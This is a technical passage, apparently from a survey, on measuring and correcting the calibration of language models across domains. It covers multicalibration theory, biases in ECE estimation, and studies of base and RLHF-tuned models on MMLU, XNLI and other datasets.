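The algorithm estimates accuracy from labelled examples, so it never knows δ exactly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that if the estimates are accurate enough, each patch still lowers the squared error by at least α²/16 per question in the cell. If confidence levels have width λ and the smallest group holds a share γ of all questions, every patched cell holds at least a share αλγ of them. Each patch therefore lowers the mean squared error over all questions by at least α³λγ/16. That error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) patches.

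This bound proves that the process stops, but it is a poor estimate of how long that takes. With α and λ at 0.1 and a smallest group of 2%, it allows 8 million patches. The proof also shows that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, since each patch improves the predictions on average.

### Why a global temperature lacks this guarantee

Scaling by a global temperature adjusts confidence using only the logits, so it cannot calibrate two domains with the same logits but different accuracies, even with unlimited fitting data. A patch can calibrate both because it also uses the question's group.

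With 57 subjects and ten confidence levels, multicalibration sets 570 conditions, and a single global temperature has to satisfy them all, even when the logits differ between groups. It could do so if the base model was multicalibrated and preference tuning raised all its probabilities to the same power.

### Unlisted groups and rare groups

The guarantee covers only the listed groups. Suppose the model in the example were 75% accurate on law questions in English and history questions in Spanish, but 55% accurate on law questions in Spanish and history questions in English. Its accuracy would be 65% on each subject and in each language, matching its confidence of 0.65, so the algorithm would make no patches. But the model would be overconfident by 10 points on law questions in Spanish. The algorithm could detect this only if the list included combinations of subject and language.

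*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, raised the same objection to predefined lists. It favoured a test by Feng and colleagues that searches all the subgroups in the audit data. Searching more widely helps find groups nobody thought to list, but measuring calibration in small groups still requires enough labelled examples from them.

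Rarer groups need more labels. The number of labels that suffices for the 2017 algorithm grows with 1/γ^(3/2), so protecting a group that makes up 1% of the questions takes about 32 times as many labels as protecting one that makes up 10%. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established how much any algorithm could improve on this as the target error ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs a number of labels proportional to about 1/ε², so halving the error takes roughly four times as many labels. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ when the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error takes roughly eight times as many.

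For a short, fixed list of groups, the required sample size again grows as 1/ε², because it is enough to split the data into every combination of groups and predict the average accuracy of each. Each combination needs its own labels, so the total grows with the number of combinations. Fifty-seven separate subjects give 57 combinations, but crossing them with 20 languages gives 1,140. This method also gives every question in a combination the same confidence, so it cannot separate likely errors from answers that are probably correct within that combination.

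These theoretical rates also use an error measure that gives small groups little weight. If the model is overconfident by 30 points on a subject that makes up one fifty-seventh of the questions, that adds only about 0.005 to the measure. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst ECE of any group, computed within the group so that a small group's error is not scaled down. An audit of subjects or languages needs a within-group measure like this, even though it is noisy for small groups.

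### Can training produce multicalibration by itself?

Fixing a violation of multicalibration can lower the squared error, but it also makes the network larger. A network may therefore have the lowest error of any network its size and still be miscalibrated on some group. Even logistic regression, a very small family of models with the same form as temperature scaling with two options, can reach its lowest loss without being calibrated.

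Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that this rarely happens with large networks. They describe a group and confidence level by an auditor, a function c with values between −1 and 1. It might be 1 for law questions answered at 0.8 and 0 for everything else. With f(x) as the prediction and y as the outcome, the size of the violation is

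$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\bigr]\bigr|$$

Suppose a network with k nodes can compute each auditor. Then for all but at most (k+2)/α network sizes, every network whose expected squared loss is within ε of the minimum for its size has no violation above √(α+ε).

The proof starts from the patching argument. If a network has a violation of size β, adding the auditor's k nodes and two more lowers its loss by at least β². A large violation is therefore possible only if the network's loss is far from the best for its size or if k+2 extra nodes would lower the best possible loss substantially. The best loss starts no higher than 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop by more than α at only a limited number of sizes.

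For auditors with 1,000 nodes and α = 0.01, at most about 100,000 sizes are exceptions. At every other size, a network with the minimum loss has no violation above 0.1. This bound is too loose to rule out large errors in small domains, because an error of 10 points in a subject that makes up 2% of the data is a violation of only 0.002. To rule out an error of that size, α + ε must be at most four millionths. If both are two millionths, training has to come within two millionths of the lowest possible loss, and the number of possible exceptions rises to about 500 million.

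The theorem concerns the best networks that exist, not the ones training finds, and it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". They do see a partial match with language-model pretraining. The result extends to cross-entropy, the log loss used in pretraining, and most large language models see their training text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Even then, the guarantee would apply to an average over all the pretraining text, and exam questions in law or chemistry are a tiny part of that text.

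Preference tuning does not meet the assumptions. RLHF maximises a predicted reward, which does not require the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are correct. DPO minimises a log loss, but it learns to predict which of two answers people preferred. A perfect DPO run could therefore give calibrated predictions of preference in every domain and still leave the probabilities of correct answers miscalibrated.

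Supervised tuning uses the right kind of loss, but on so few examples that a low loss on them may not carry over to new questions. The theorem therefore gives only a weak reason to expect a base model to be calibrated within large groups, and no reason to expect this of a preference-tuned model, so calibration within groups has to be measured.

### Pooled ECE never exceeds the domain average

Measurement has a trap of its own. In an audit that uses the same confidence bins for every domain, let n_dm be the number of questions from domain d in bin m, and g_dm their mean confidence minus their accuracy. The pooled ECE adds up the gaps within each bin before taking the absolute value. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, so

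$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_m\Bigl|\sum_d n_{dm}\,g_{dm}\Bigr|\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_m\sum_d n_{dm}\,|g_{dm}|=\sum_d\frac{n_d}{n}\,\text{ECE}_d$$

where n_d is the number of questions in domain d. The two sides are equal only if no bin contains gaps of opposite sign.

The inequality holds for every model and every way of dividing the questions, including a random one. An auditor who finds a pooled ECE of 0.02 and an average domain ECE of 0.08 has therefore not yet shown that the domains differ. To show that, the auditor would need to establish that the gap is larger than chance would produce.

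The average has to weight each domain by its size. *The Confidence Trap* by Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested how confidently six open-weight language models predict gendered pronouns. On one dataset, Gemma-2-9B (apparently the base version) had a pooled ECE of 0.327, with 0.330 when it predicted a male pronoun and 0.204 when it predicted a female one. The plain average of the two, 0.267, is lower than the pooled figure, but the inequality still holds because it uses the weighted average. If the bins were the same, it implies that roughly 97% or more of the predictions were male.

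### How much error appears by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE above zero. If it gives ten answers at 0.7, it may get six right, or eight, and either result counts as an error of 0.1. The absolute value turns random misses in both directions into positive numbers, so they add up instead of averaging out. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding. If σ is the standard error of the accuracy in a bin, the expected absolute gap under perfect calibration is

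$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8\,\sigma$$

If a calibrated model's confidence is always about 0.7 and we sort its answers to 100 questions into ten bins of ten, the standard deviation σ of each bin's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 0.145, and the expected ECE is about 0.12. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of questions, still split equally among ten bins, with the uncertainty in the signed gap for comparison.

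| Questions | Comparable part of MMLU | Expected ECE under perfect calibration | 95% margin for the signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Smallest subjects | 0.12 | ±9 points |
| 250 | Average subject | 0.07 | ±6 points |
| 1,500 | Professional law, the largest subject | 0.03 | ±2 points |
| 14,000 | Whole test set | 0.01 | ±1 point |

If MMLU's 57 subjects were all the same size, a model of this kind that was perfectly calibrated in every subject would still have a pooled ECE of 0.01 and an average subject ECE of 0.07 because of sampling noise. When subjects differ in size, ranking them by ECE would also tend to put the smallest ones at the top.

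The calibration error expected from sampling noise depends on the model's accuracy as well as the number of questions. With 250 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.08 in a subject where it is right half the time and 0.05 where it is right 90% of the time. A model therefore looks worse calibrated on hard subjects than on easy ones even when it is not.

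This bias also makes recalibration look less effective than it is. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) showed with simulated models that the better calibrated a model is, the more its measured ECE depends on sample size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and temperature scaling then lowers its confidence to 0.7. The true error falls from 0.20 to zero, but the measured ECE falls only from about 0.21 to 0.12. An auditor could mistake the remaining 0.12 for overconfidence that the global temperature failed to remove.

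### What studies of the estimators found

Most of the work on this bias concerns image classifiers, which have had no preference tuning, but the arithmetic is the same for any model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) simulated classifiers with known calibration errors and confidences like those of real networks. The usual ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, was especially biased for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased results, because image classifiers are often so confident that most examples fall into the top equal-width bin.

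Roelofs and colleagues found that the choice of estimator affected which of three repairs, including temperature scaling, looked best for each of ten image classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. A version that uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin led to the same choice for seven.

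They also simulated how often an auditor would miss a real calibration error at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, the error had to be above 10% to be detected. The simulations used a root-mean-square version of the error and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, so these figures apply only roughly to a language model. Still, all but a few of MMLU's subjects have fewer than 500 test questions.

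Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, distinguished two biases in ECE estimates. Wide bins lower the estimate by hiding errors that cancel inside them, while small samples raise it. The upward bias grows with the number of bins and is weaker for more accurate models. In one family of temperature-scaled image classifiers, ECE increased with classification error when one number of bins was used and decreased when another was used. A claim that a model is worse calibrated in its weak subjects could also reverse with the number of bins.

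An individual group's ECE can also depend on the binning method. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, computed the ECE of 1,248 groups with both kinds of bins. The averages were close, at 0.069 for equal width and 0.076 for equal counts, but the two values for a single group differed by as much as 0.069. The gap in the worst bin averaged 0.341, about five times the mean ECE. Some of that gap is probably noise, since a perfectly calibrated model with ten answers at 0.7 confidence in each of ten bins would have a worst gap of about 0.27.

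Auditors can correct for much of the bias. Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimate the true error as the value that would produce the observed error on average, or as zero if the observed error is no larger than chance alone would produce. An ECE of 0.12 on 100 questions would become roughly zero. In their simulations of clinical models, applying one correction factor to the whole calibration curve removed the most bias, though it could make estimates slightly less accurate when the bias was already small.

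*V-ECE* by Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to part of the data and measuring how much it improves predictions on the rest. A correction that has only fitted noise will not help on new questions, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true error. In tests on two-class predictions from tabular data, versions of this method overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of cases, compared with 69% to 98% for most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

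### What a sound audit needs

Auditors should first report the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, with an interval for each domain. Random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so sampling noise does not bias the gap upward. Its standard error is the standard deviation of (confidence − correctness), with correctness counted as 1 or 0, divided by the square root of the number of questions. With confidence near 0.7, a gap of 9 points on 100 questions is at the edge of what chance would produce, while the same gap on 1,500 questions is more than seven standard errors from zero. When a domain is large enough, auditors should also report the gap separately for high and low confidence, since overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in the other.

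*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, measures calibration error on a common scale for groups of different sizes, without bins. It sorts a group's answers by confidence, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence, and divides the range of that total by the sampling variation expected under perfect calibration. The result averages about 1.6 for a large, perfectly calibrated group, so only clearly higher values suggest a real error.

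Shuffling the domain labels shows how much apparent difference between domains arises by chance. The auditor keeps each question's confidence and correctness, randomly reassigns the labels while keeping every domain the same size, and recomputes the average domain ECE or the spread of the signed gaps. This is repeated a thousand times. If calibration differs by domain, the real value should be unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

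Shuffling only among questions with similar confidence is best, because a free shuffle would mix hard subjects with easy ones and erase differences in difficulty that a calibrated model should reflect. Shuffling within confidence bins tests whether accuracy at a given confidence depends on the domain.

The temperature must be tested on different questions from those used to fit it. This matters even more for finer corrections, because 57 temperatures can fit the noise in 57 small samples and seem to remove errors that were never there. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues recognised an additional risk in patching. Each patch changes which questions fall into the next cell, so the labels influence the choice of cells as well as the corrections. The simplest remedy is to use fresh labels for every patch, but they reduced the number of labels needed by adding noise to the algorithm's accuracy estimates,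 which limits how much it can learn about any single example. Auditors should also choose the domains and bins before looking at the results, so that the results don't influence the choice.

Testing many domains produces false alarms. With 57 subjects and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a perfectly calibrated model will fail nearly three tests on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which widens the margin on 100 questions from 9 points to 15. The auditor can instead record the largest standardised gap in each shuffle and flag only the domains whose standardised gaps exceed nearly all of these maxima. This method also works when groups overlap.

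After such a correction, an audit needs about 1,460 questions in a domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at confidences near 0.7. In MMLU, only professional law has that many. For a 10-point gap, the audit needs about 365, still more than most subjects have. A model may therefore pass the test on a small subject and still be seriously miscalibrated there.

An audit can more easily show that calibration differs between subjects than identify which subjects are miscalibrated. Suppose 57 subjects have 250 questions each and their signed gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Variances add, so the true gaps have a standard deviation of roughly √(5² − 2.9²), or 4 points. The audit could then conclude that one temperature had left real differences between subjects, even if hardly any subject failed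 its own test.

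## Audits of base models: differences that exist before preference tuning

A temperature that exactly reverses the effect of preference tuning restores the base model's probabilities, including any errors in them. Suppose a base model answers two-option questions in law and history with 0.80 confidence, and is right 70% of the time in law and 90% in history. If tuning squares and rescales its probabilities, T = 2 returns confidence to 0.80, and the model is again overconfident by 10 points in law and underconfident by 10 in history. Differences in calibration between domains that remain after temperature scaling may therefore have existed before the tuning.

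Two studies have looked for this unevenness in base models. Neither tested a preference-tuned model, so their results don't show the effects of preference tuning.

### Subjects within MMLU

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) reported an early result in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. They measured the ECE of LLaMA-65B, a base model, on all of MMLU and on each of its 57 subjects. The pooled ECE was lower than the ECE of most subjects. In one example, a mixture of five subjects had an ECE of 0.02, but each subject had a higher ECE on its own. Virology's was the highest, 250% above the mixture's, or about 0.07. Li and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in some subjects had cancelled underconfidence in others.

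Sampling noise could produce the same pattern, so the example illustrates cancellation well but does not establish it. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated in every MMLU subject, the average subject ECE would be about 0.07 and the pooled ECE about 0.01. The virology ECE is no higher than chance would give for a subject of average size. Five such subjects pooled together would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so chance could also explain the mixture's 0.02.

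The evidence of real error is firmer for an older base model, GPT-3. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, found that GPT-3's mean confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 points on individual subjects. On a subject with 100 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points, or 17 after a Bonferroni correction for 57 subjects. But this was before any temperature scaling, and a global temperature might have removed much of the gap.

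Li and colleagues recognised that subjects with few questions made their calibration curves jagged, so they repeated the experiment on XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *XNLI* (2018) describes a set of 750 English examples from each of ten kinds of text, which professional translators put into other languages. Li and colleagues treated each combination of text type and language as a domain, giving 150 domains across 15 languages. Each domain has about 750 examples, and at that size a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.04.

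### A recalibrator that sees twenty questions

The XNLI results and the main MMLU results are for mixtures of domains, which Li and colleagues call slices. They built each slice by drawing a random number of domains, five on average, and giving each a random weight, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They made 20,000 slices for training and 2,000 for testing. Because a slice usually pools several domains, calibration errors in different domains can still cancel when its ECE is computed.

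They then trained a second language model, based on LLaMA-7B, to correct the first model's confidence. This recalibrator takes 20 questions from a slice, without their answers, and predicts how accurate the first model is at different levels of confidence. The 20 questions are meant to be enough to identify the subject matter, as the first few queries in a user's session might be. Labelled questions are needed only to train the recalibrator, not to apply it to a new slice.

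The recalibrator predicts a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among all answers above a given confidence. It predicts precision at ten thresholds and interpolates linearly between them. The accuracy within each confidence bin then follows from the difference in correct answers between its two thresholds. Suppose a slice has 100 answers above 0.8, with a predicted precision of 0.85, and 60 of them are above 0.9, with a predicted precision of 0.95. The predicted numbers of correct answers are 85 and 57. That leaves 28 correct among the 40 answers between 0.8 and 0.9, so the corrected confidence for those 40 is 0.70.

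The table gives the average ECE over the test slices. The last column uses slices made from ten XNLI domains that Li and colleagues left out of training. PaLM2-Large is a Google model.

| Correction | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2-Large, XNLI | PaLM2-Large, XNLI, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| Global temperature | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
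| Temperature fitted to 20 labelled questions from the slice | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| One precision curve for all slices | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Recalibrator | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Curve computed from the slice's own labels | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

On MMLU, a global temperature left PaLM2-Large's calibration error unchanged and reduced LLaMA-65B's only slightly. The recalibrator cut the remaining error by 16% for PaLM2-Large and 25% for LLaMA-65B. It had lower ECE than the global temperature on 62% of slices for PaLM2-Large and 76% for LLaMA-65B. Results for LLaMA-30B were similar. Its ECE was 0.093 before correction, 0.090 with a global temperature and 0.074 with the recalibrator.

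This comparison put the global temperature at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues chose it from a short list of values to minimise ECE on the pooled training data, whereas the usual method minimises log loss. If errors in different subjects cancel in the pool, T = 1 looks close to ideal even when individual subjects have large errors. Minimising log loss might have given a different temperature, but that temperature would still have been a compromise between subjects.

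### How much of the gain comes from knowing the domain

Noise probably does not explain LLaMA-65B's slice ECE of 0.109. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03 in a slice of five average-sized subjects and 0.07 in a slice of one. PaLM2-Large's 0.063 is closer to what chance could produce, especially since a fifth of the slices contain only one subject. Comparing corrections on the same slices is safer than interpreting each ECE on its own, because noise affects every correction roughly equally.

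Even that comparison may favour the recalibrator on MMLU. Li and colleagues excluded the 20 questions shown to it at test time from its training data, but they don't describe doing the same for the other questions in the test slices. If a subject's 100 questions happened to be unusually hard for LLaMA-65B, the recalibrator could have learned this in training and benefited from it in testing. A single temperature cannot adjust for such chance differences in each of the 57 subjects. The curve computed from a slice's own labels has an even greater advantage of this kind, so its ECE of about 0.01 is not a realistic target.

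The held-out XNLI domains are a better test, and the recalibrator still beat the global temperature on them, by 0.049 to 0.061. However, they are not entirely new to the recalibrator, because each kind of text appears in 15 languages and Li and colleagues held out only ten domains in total. Translations of the same sentence pairs were therefore still available for training.

The XNLI columns also suggest that most of the improvement had little to do with domains. One precision curve shared by all slices lowered the ECE from 0.057 with the global temperature to 0.049, and the recalibrator lowered it by only another 0.004. On the new domains, the two reductions were 0.009 and 0.003. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain over a global temperature therefore came from a correction with a more flexible shape, which is what errors within a domain require, and the rest required knowing what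 the questions were about.

On MMLU, the shared curve did worse than no correction for PaLM2-Large. This may be a side effect of using precision rather than evidence that subjects need different treatment. The precision of answers above 0.5 confidence depends on how many are far above 0.5, as well as on calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model answers easy subjects at 0.9 confidence and hard ones at 0.6, their precision curves differ, and a shared curve fits neither. MMLU questions range from elementary to professional level, so its subjects probably differ more in confidence than XNLI's domains do.

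The fourth comparison, a separate temperature for each slice, failed everywhere. Twenty labelled questions are too few to fit even one number reliably, and on XNLI this raised the ECE by more than half. When labels are scarce, a global temperature may work better even if the model needs different temperatures in different domains.

Li and colleagues also used the recalibrator to find a confidence threshold above which 90% of answers are right. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, a threshold from the shared curve met this target in 64% of slices, while one from the recalibrator met it in 85%. Most of that difference came from penalising overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates during training. With equal penalties, the recalibrator met the target in only 68% of slices.

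Together, the MMLU and XNLI results make it likely that base models' calibration really does differ somewhat between domains, and that a global temperature leaves these differences mostly unchanged. Because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, the results give little evidence about which domains are overconfident. Li and colleagues left instruction-tuned and RLHF models to future work.

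### Searching without named domains

School subjects and languages are groupings that people find convenient, and a model's errors need not follow them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups of questions with similar calibration errors without naming the groups in advance. Their central object is the miscalibration field,

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y-f(X)\mid X=x\bigr]$$

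where f(x) is the model's confidence on input x and Y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sign is the opposite of the signed gap's, so a negative value means overconfidence. Two questions can have the same confidence and very different values of δ, which is exactly the situation a global temperature cannot handle.

Nobody can measure the field at a single question. An answer given at 0.8 contributes a residual of +0.2 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong, and neither number reveals whether 0.8 was a reasonable confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore average the residuals r_i of similar questions whose answers they know:

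$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},\qquad K(x,x_i)=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

This is a kernel average. The weight K is close to 1 for very similar questions and falls towards zero as they become less alike, at a rate set by σ. If ten equally close neighbours all have confidence 0.8 and the model answers six correctly, the average residual is (6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8)/10, or −0.2, which means the model is overconfident by an estimated 20 percentage points in that neighbourhood.

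The estimate depends on which questions count as similar. The function φ is a small neural network that turns the language model's internal state after reading a prompt into a list of 128 numbers, and two questions are similar if their lists are close. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained φ to maximize the average of δ̂². If a neighbourhood contains equal numbers of questions with residuals averaging +0.1 and −0.1, its estimate is zero and adds nothing to that average. Separating the two groups gives a δ̂² of 0.01 for each. The training therefore separates questions whose errors would otherwise cancel.

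This goal alone could be met uselessly by making every question its own neighbourhood, so that the estimate only repeats whether the answer was right. A penalty therefore discourages neighbourhoods with a total weight below 20. The evaluation also uses separate questions, with 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for choosing settings such as σ, and 10% for the final test. On artificial data with three clusters, whose true errors were known, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the real one.

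### Twelve base models on four datasets

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to twelve base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They chose base models partly because their confidences span a wider range than those of tuned models. Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the medical dataset MedMCQA. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of responses with a human judgement of which is better. Developers use such data for preference tuning, but here the untuned models only had to guess the preferred response.

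For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, they marked questions with an estimated field below −0.05 as overconfident and those above 0.05 as underconfident. They then computed each region's calibration error on the test questions, using a smoothed ECE without hard bins. The worst-slice gap, which is the error of the worse region minus the error of the whole test set, was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations.

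| Dataset | Combinations with a gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap | Model with the largest gap | Share of test questions in that region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 | Qwen3 (8B) | 36% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 | Llama 3.2 (1B) | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 | Gemma 3 (1B) | 0.7% |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst region in these 18 combinations contains 41% of the test questions on average. However, the sizes they list average only about 26%, ranging from 0.7% to 48%. By either average, the regions are often large, but MMLU-Pro's largest gap comes from about eight questions.

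The HH-RLHF results need separate treatment because confidence there means the probability that the first response is the preferred one. Suppose a model gives the first response 0.20 when the right figure is 0.35. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar classify this positive residual as underconfidence, yet the model is overconfident in its actual choice, the second response, which it gives 0.80 instead of 0.65. A model that was overconfident in its choice on every pair would therefore show both underconfident and overconfident regions, and one temperature could correct them all. Without HH-RLHF, 11 of 36 combinations reach 0.06.

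A large gap does not by itself rule out a simple correction on the other datasets either. If a model is overconfident only when its confidence is above 0.9, the search can pick out those questions, and their error will exceed the average. An evaluator could fix this with a single curve that maps confidence to accuracy. Applying such corrections and measuring the remaining error would give stronger evidence.

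### What temperature scaling did in each region

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared temperature scaling with two other methods. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls as confidence rises, and a local correction adjusts confidence on each question according to the question's estimated field. Averaged over the models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression both improved calibration on the full test sets. Their effect was less consistent within the miscalibrated regions, and they often worsened calibration on well-calibrated questions. The local correction reduced the error in both kinds of miscalibrated region without worsening calibration on the well-calibrated questions.

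We would expect this pattern if a single temperature were a compromise between groups that need different ones. The failure of isotonic regression is stronger evidence, because that method can correct any error that depends on confidence alone, provided accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. The errors it cannot correct must come from questions that have the same confidence but differ in accuracy.

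Some of the damage from temperature scaling may come from how it was applied. T was fitted to a yes-or-no outcome, whether the top answer was right. If it was also applied to that single confidence, a temperature above 1 would move 0.4 up towards 0.5, whereas ordinary temperature scaling on four options would move it down towards 0.25. Base models often have top confidences below 0.5 on hard questions, so the difference could matter especially on MMLU-Pro.

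The local correction's advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region grew as calibration varied more, measured by the standard deviation of the estimated field. This comparison somewhat favours the local method because the same field defined the regions and supplied the correction, although neither step used the test labels.

### Permutation checks

A search through many possible regions will find some that look bad by chance. To measure this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels in the training and validation data, repeated the whole search, and evaluated the resulting regions on the real test labels. They did this 20 times for each of six combinations that had already shown moderate or high variation. The gap from the original search was larger than the gap from the shuffled search every time.

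| Dataset and model | Real gap | Average gap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 (14B) | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 (3B) | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 (1.7B) | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 (8B) | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.084 | 0.000 |

For the 8B Qwen3 model, shuffled labels produced an average gap of 0.063, just above the cut-off of 0.06. The cut-off therefore doesn't always separate real structure from artefacts, and the other twelve combinations that passed it had no shuffled-label check. Repeating the search from different random starting points gave similar fields, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98, so the six audited results are at least reproducible.

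The shuffle also exchanged labels among all questions, but exchanging them only among questions with similar confidence is a more informative test. A free shuffle makes accuracy in the training data the same at every confidence level, so high-confidence answers look overconfident and low-confidence ones underconfident. The search can then find regions that mostly just group answers by high or low confidence, which may be why the shuffled Qwen3 runs still produced sizeable gaps.

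### Uniform overconfidence, and regions that are not subjects

The search found little or nothing in many combinations. On MedMCQA, the gap was below 0.005 for all three Qwen3 and all three Gemma 3 models. A gap near zero can mean good calibration everywhere or a similar error everywhere, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found mostly uniform overconfidence in some combinations.

A global temperature should work well in those cases, though usually not perfectly. Suppose a model is overconfident by 10 points on two groups of two-option questions, with confidence 0.95 on one and 0.70 on the other. The groups need temperatures of 1.70 and 2.09, respectively. At T = 1.9, the model is underconfident by 2.5 points on the first group and overconfident by 1 point on the second, errors that few users would notice.

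When the search found regions, they did not match subjects closely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined this in one case, the 8B Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro. The model's raw internal states grouped questions partly by subject, while the learned representation grouped them mainly by calibration error, with subjects mixed inside each region. Averaging over neighbours in the raw internal states mostly recovered general overconfidence. It found a positive worst-slice gap in 58% of combinations, compared with 80% for the learned representation.

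An audit by subject could therefore miss such a region, and giving each subject its own temperature would not correct it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not explain what the questions in a region have in common, so a user can locate a region with their method and still not know how to recognise it.

### Larger base models

In several model families, the estimated field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that abilities improve unevenly with size, so that confidence comes to match accuracy in some areas while errors persist or grow in others. If this is right, larger models would enter preference tuning with more uneven calibration, and a global temperature would leave more miscalibration uncorrected.

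The evidence for a trend with model size is mixed. On HH-RLHF, Qwen3's worst-slice gap rose from 0.083 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.101 at 4 billion and 0.132 at 8 billion. On MMLU, its gaps at the same sizes were 0.074, 0.062 and 0.069, and on MedMCQA the gap was 0.002 at all three sizes. Llama's gap on MMLU rose from 0.038 at 1 billion parameters to 0.124 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.064 at 8 billion.

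The variation of the field can also grow for reasons unrelated to calibration. On HH-RLHF, its standard deviation rose from 0.154 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.199 in the largest, but after shuffling it rose even more, from 0.092 to 0.174. This would happen if the larger model spread its confidences more widely. For Ministral 3, the standard deviation rose from 0.126 at 3 billion parameters to 0.173 at 14 billion, but fell after shuffling, so the increase looks genuine. Each family has only three sizes, none above 14 billion parameters, so the trend is too uncertain to extend to models many times larger.

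## Post-trained models checked field by field

Few researchers have applied one temperature to a post-trained model and then measured its calibration in each domain separately. Most pool their questions or fit a new temperature for every dataset. The clearest test of a global temperature used models trained on labelled answers, so the evidence about preference-tuned models is mostly indirect.

### One temperature on three evaluations

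The best-known evidence that one temperature can correct calibration across domains comes from a short experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. A model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very poorly calibrated, but setting T = 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three separate evaluations. If tuning had sharpened the model's predictions to very different degrees across the three, a shared temperature should have left it visibly overconfident or underconfident on at least one.

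In an earlier test of gender bias, similar RLHF models had bias scores close to those of an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature. This suggests that tuning had also sharpened probabilities on tasks very different from exam questions.

The results are calibration curves without numerical error values. Each curve pools a whole evaluation, so errors in different subjects could cancel. The curves also count every answer option as a prediction. In a four-option test, three quarters of those predictions are for options other than the model's top answer, so a curve near the diagonal is weaker evidence about the top answer's calibration than it seems.

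Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. Many newer models go through several stages of tuning, so a result from 2022 may not apply to them.

### Moving a temperature to a new test

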